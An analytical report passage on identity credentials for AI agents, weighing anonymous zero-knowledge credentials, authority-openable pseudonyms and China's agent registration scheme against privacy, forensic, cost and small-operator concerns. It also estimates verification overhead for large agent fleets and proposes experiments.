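A record that names the operator of every agent would speed up investigations, but it could also reveal to every service who is behind each request. Strict identification can shut out people who can't afford it, and every check takes computing time. Whether identification is worth having everywhere depends on how large these drawbacks are and how much they can be reduced through better design.

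### What a zero-knowledge credential hides

Privacy is a minor issue for the purchasing agent, because the supplier needs the company's name for the invoice anyway. But suppose the employee also has an agent at home and asks it to find out what several pharmacies charge for an antidepressant. The pharmacies want to know that the agent acts for a real adult, but she doesn't want them to know who she is.

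An anonymous credential can let an agent prove a fact about its user without identifying her. An issuer, such as her bank, signs a list of facts about her, including her name and date of birth. The agent then proves to a pharmacy that it holds a valid signature on a list with an early enough birth date, without showing the signature or the rest of the list. *OrionLink* (2026), a design for logging in through an intermediary, uses credentials of this kind. These credentials are unlinkable, meaning a pharmacy can't tell whether two proofs came from the same one.

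A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a small example, the agent's secret is 7 and its public number is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ is divided by 23.

1. The agent picks a random number, say 3, and sends the remainder of 2³, which is 8.
2. The pharmacy replies with a random challenge, say 4.
3. The agent computes 3 + 4 × 7 = 31 and sends 9, because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here and 31 − 22 = 9.
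4. The pharmacy checks that 2⁹ and 8 × 13⁴ leave the same remainder. Both leave 6.

Without the secret, an agent could prepare for only one of the possible challenges. The answer 9 doesn't reveal the secret, because any possible secret could produce it with some choice of random number. Real systems use numbers far too large for anyone to find the secret by trial and error. The public number 13 would still identify the agent at every pharmacy, so an anonymous credential disguises the signature differently for each proof.

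### What the pattern of checks reveals

Otsuka and colleagues point out that an observer can still record that a check took place, when, and with which verifier, even if the proof hides everything else. They cite an analysis that found 144 machine identities for every human one in large organisations, and argue that an observer could use the combined log of these checks to trace what all of an organisation's agents do.

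However, someone must be able to combine the records into one log. A company's own gateway can do this, as can an issuer that verifiers contact each time they check whether a credential is still valid, but a single pharmacy has only its own records. Issuers can avoid learning about individual checks by publishing a list of withdrawn credentials for verifiers to consult instead.

Her privacy also depends on how many other people could have made the same request. If 2,000 people hold the bank's credential but only four of their agents contact pharmacies in her town that night, she is hidden among four people. A delivery address would identify her. Agents could hide the timing of their checks by sending one every 15 minutes, whether or not they need it, but an agent that needs five checks a day would then send 96. Checks of an agent's current state may reveal still more, such as its progress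 on a task, and *AgentDID* leaves that problem to future work.

This kind of privacy removes the links that investigators need. If someone's agent defrauds five pharmacies, investigators have to connect the five visits and trace them to a person. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that no current framework provides both useful forensic logs and meaningful privacy.

### Pseudonyms that an authority can open

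One reply is to hide the link from businesses and let an authority restore it. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe such a system, which Chinese state bodies built for launch in the third quarter of 2026. It divides the link between an agent and its owner into two halves:

1. The Ministry of Public Security checks the owner's identity once, including her face. It gives the State Information Center a reference number without her name.
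2. The Center links each of her agents' public keys to that number.
3. On each call to a service that demands it, the agent proves that it belongs to a verified person. The service keeps the proof.
4. After a crime, a legal authority compels the Center to give up the agent's reference number, then compels the ministry to say whose number it is.

A thief who steals one database gets either names or agents but cannot match them, and services have no names to leak or sell. But nothing technical stops an improper request, and one state controls both bodies. Each body can log its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the logs. Tracing that begins with serious crime may spread to civil disputes or minor infractions. A criminal can also pay someone to pass the face check once and then link any number of agents to that person. The system's builders acknowledge these problems but report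 no measurements.

The system also lets services link an agent's requests, because the agent's public identifier is the same everywhere. The pharmacies could pool their records and learn that one agent had asked all of them about the same drug. He and colleagues defend the stable identifier because it lets others reach the agent. But an agent that only makes calls does not need a public address and could use a different pseudonym at each service, as personhood credentials let people do.

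They compare three designs:

| Design | Who can name the owner | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The owner holds her own credentials | The owner | She can refuse after causing harm |
| Two agencies hold half the link each | An authority that compels both | One state may control both agencies |
| Several parties hold shares of a key | Any group of the required size | Hard to run, and one state may appoint every party |

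He and colleagues concede that the shared key protects best against abuse, because no one can open a pseudonym without enough shares. It can also be more dependable. Suppose each party has a 10% chance of cooperating with an improper request and a separate 10% chance of being unavailable for a proper one. If the system requires two parties out of two, improper requests succeed 1% of the time and proper ones 81%. If it requires three out of five, the figures are 0.9% and 99.1%. These figures assume that the parties act independently, which is doubtful if one government appoints them.

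Pseudonyms that an authority can open therefore resolve much of the conflict with businesses, but little of the conflict with a state that its courts don't restrain. He and colleagues advise against using such systems in a state like that, and decline to judge whether China is one. They also stress that linking an agent is voluntary under current law, though it may not stay voluntary in practice. Lin and Zhang (2026) report in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* that agents in key industries received more than 2,000 traceable identity codes in July. Under a November notice, agents preinstalled on phones and wearables should also carry such a code, according to 天极网's *工信部为智能体终端立规*.

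Separate Chinese rules on digital identity, which take effect on 1 March 2027 and encourage its use for agents, try to protect privacy while allowing audits. unwire.hk's *內地數碼身份新規 2027 年 3 月 1 日施行 港澳居民可憑回鄉證申請* (2026) reports that services may not use verification records for profiling or targeted marketing, but the authorities that verify identities must keep complete records for audit.

### Whether strict rules create unregistered agents

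Otsuka and colleagues also argue that strict identification can be self-defeating. If a company blocks every agent without a company credential, and employees can't easily get credentials for useful agents they have built, they run those agents on outside accounts, beyond the company's logs and policies. Otsuka and colleagues call this a structural property of enforcement but offer no data on how often it happens.

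A 2026 survey by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, found that 82% of organisations were confident they could govern their agents, but that on average only 47.1% of an organisation's agents were monitored or secured. These figures are hard to compare directly because the first is a share of organisations and the second a share of agents. But even if the other 18% of organisations monitored or secured none of their agents, the confident ones would cover only 57% of theirs on average. That suggests overconfidence, unless the unmonitored agents are mostly harmless.

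Gravitee (2026) gives inconsistent figures in a press release about a survey of 750 technology executives. It reports that 47% of agents are *not* monitored, but also that more than 1.5 million of 3 million agents are ungoverned. The number of unmonitored agents would be 1.41 million at 47% and 1.59 million at 52.9%, so the version that Otsuka and colleagues cite is probably right.

Other surveys find a gap between confidence and control. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 94% of 202 IT and security leaders were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure it. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), 47% of 306 security executives were confident they could identify every agent in their environment. Security companies paid for both surveys, and neither result shows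 that strict rules caused the problem.

The little evidence on causes is mixed. In Okta's *Survey* (2026) of 150 decision-makers, 69% said security concerns were slowing their adoption of agents. Some companies with strict rules may therefore adopt fewer agents, or adopt them later, rather than end up with more hidden ones. Uncontrolled access is also common where there are no strict rules. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 servers that offer tools to agents through MCP, none of which had authentication. Convenience may explain much of what Otsuka and colleagues attribute to enforcement.

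Strict rules can reduce harm even if they cause some agents to be hidden. Suppose a company has 100 unregistered agents, each with a 5% chance of a serious incident in a year, for an expected total of five incidents. Under a strict rule, 60 are registered and their risk falls to 1%, while the other 40 are hidden. The rule increases the expected number of incidents only if the hidden agents' risk rises above 11%. A company can't do this calculation without knowing how many agents were hidden, and nobody seems to have measured that.

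Identification requirements can disadvantage small operators even if they don't mind being identified. If the staff and software for managing credentials cost $20,000 a year, a company with 10,000 agents pays $2 per agent, while a shop with five pays $4,000 per agent. A service that rejects agents without such credentials is therefore partly selecting them by the size of their owners. Otsuka and colleagues note that decentralised identifiers don't remove this barrier, because somebody still has to run the registries and revocation lists.

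Letting everybody register through an automatic process removes the barrier but also most of the benefit. MCP took this approach to registering client software, and South criticises the approach for creating large numbers of anonymous clients. A middle course has worked for websites. Since 2015 the non-profit Let's Encrypt has automatically issued free certificates to anyone who can prove control of a web address. The certificates don't verify that a site's owner is honest, and fraudsters get them too, but a small shop's website can now have the same encrypted connection as a bank's. Prakash's protocol offers something similar for agents by letting an operator with a web address publish an agent's keys there.

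### A day's cost for ten thousand agents

Otsuka and colleagues warn that the work of verification grows faster than the number of agents, because if every agent talks to every other, the number of handshakes grows with the square of the number of agents. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a thousand agents have 499,500 pairs and ten thousand have 49,995,000, about a hundred times as many.

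The formula is right, but agents rarely talk to every other agent. If each of 10,000 agents calls 20 others, there are at most 200,000 connections, and doubling the number of agents only doubles that maximum. Two agents can also reuse a session for many messages after one handshake. Even if every pair of the 10,000 agents checked each other's signatures once a day, the checks would take one processor core 82 minutes at Prakash's 0.049 milliseconds per check.

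The number of calls is a better guide to the computation required. Suppose each of the 10,000 agents makes 2,000 calls a day, or 20 million in total, and the receiving services check every one. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) reports 14.7 milliseconds to make a proof that discloses only selected facts and 13.8 milliseconds to check it. A prototype in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) took about 51 milliseconds to verify a request with three delegations. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) reports that one recent system for proving a model's computation needs minutes per query. The attestation time below is assumed rather than measured.

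| Check | How often | Time each | Machine time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signature | Every call | 0.049 ms | 16 minutes |
| Selective disclosure, made and checked | Every call | 28.5 ms | 158 hours |
| Chain of three delegations | Every call | 51 ms | 283 hours |
| Hardware attestation | Hourly for each agent | 1 s (assumed) | 67 hours |
| Proof of the model's computation | Every call | At least 1 minute | At least 333,000 hours |

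At an assumed five cents an hour for a processor core, selective disclosure would cost about $8 a day and the delegation checks about $14. Proofs of computation need graphics processors, which at $2 an hour would bring their cost to more than $600,000 a day. Concern about the energy use of universal verification therefore seems justified for these proofs and exaggerated for almost everything else. Prakash found that identity checks added 2.35 milliseconds to a run with a live language model, or 0.086% of its total time.

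These estimates come from small tests on different hardware, and better software could change them greatly. Prakash reports less than a millisecond for a chain of five delegations, while the prototype took over 50 times as long for a chain of three. Delay may matter more than processor time. Across 1,200 requests of varying depth, one in 20 took the prototype longer than 197 milliseconds from start to finish. If delays are independent, a task that makes 20 such requests in a row has a 64% chance of including at least one that slow.

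Reusing sessions saves time but, like a longer-lived token, lets a withdrawn agent keep working for longer.

### Stronger checks for riskier actions

Otsuka and colleagues suggest requiring strong credentials only at high-risk decision points. A supplier might let any agent read its catalogue, ask for a signature on orders below $50, and verify the whole delegation chain on larger ones. A change of bank details could also need a fresh attestation and a person's approval. If only 1% of the fleet's 20 million calls needed the delegation check, these checks would take less than three hours of processor time a day instead of 283. Small operators could also do simple business without expensive credentials.

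This approach can miss low-risk actions that add up to a high-risk one. An agent can spend $4,900 on 100 orders of $49 each without any order reaching the $50 tier. It could also read a supplier's customer records one at a time until it has the whole list. A service can catch this by keeping a running total if one agent does everything there, but an owner can divide the work among 100 agents or ten suppliers. The total then has to track the owner across agents and services, which requires the linking that unlinkable credentials were meant to prevent.

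Random checks help somewhat. If a supplier fully checks a random 2% of small orders, it has an 87% chance of checking at least one order in a set of 100. But each order may look harmless on its own, so the check has to include the owner's recent orders, which again requires linking orders to their owner.

Cryptography can enforce simple limits while keeping users anonymous to the services they use. *How to Win the Clonewars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) describes a credential that gives its holder a fixed number of anonymous tokens per day. Each token works once, and services can't link different tokens. If someone uses a token twice, the two uses together reveal who she is. Ten tokens a day, each good for an order of up to $50, would cap an owner's daily spending at $500 however many agents or suppliers she used. Suppliers would have to share a list of used tokens, and an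 issuer would have to ensure that nobody gets two credentials. The tokens also can't detect a dangerous combination of different actions, such as a harmless-looking change to a payee followed by a small payment.

### Measuring overhead, opening records and enrolling small operators

Researchers should replace estimates like those above with measurements of whole fleets. They could replay the same kind of real traffic with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents and record processor time, energy and the slowest 1% of responses, listing the model's own share separately. They should repeat the test with different session lengths and report how long withdrawn credentials keep working. If processor time and energy per call stayed roughly constant as the fleet grew a hundredfold, researchers could drop the worry about quadratic growth for networks of that kind.

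Work on conditional audit could start from the reusable-token idea, in which the mathematics sets the condition, so no official has to be trusted to respect it. Extending this from "used a token twice" to conditions such as "took part in a fraud" is hard because software can't recognise them reliably. For those conditions, several independent parties would have to agree before an owner is identified, and each identification should add to a public count. Testers could give attackers all the records of the services and of every party except the last one needed, then check whether the attackers identify owners more often than by guessing. Investigators with a valid order should still get the right name within a day in nearly every case. He and colleagues plan to report how often authorities use their system, though they warn that a count of zero could reflect deterrence, few users or a new system.

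Fast enrolment is the easiest of the three to test, and the test would also measure displacement. A large company could introduce a strict rule in all its departments but give a random half of them a ten-minute registration process with sensible default limits. It would then use network records to compare the number of unregistered agents in each half before and after the change, since employees may not admit to them in a survey. If 30% of employees in one half and 20% in the other ran an unregistered agent, detecting the difference would take about 290 people in each half, and more if colleagues copy one another. For outside operators, researchers should record what enrolment costs a one-person business and how often services then accept its agents. Fast enrolment would be worth adopting widely if it substantially reduced the number of unregistered agents without raising the rate of incidents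 among registered ones.
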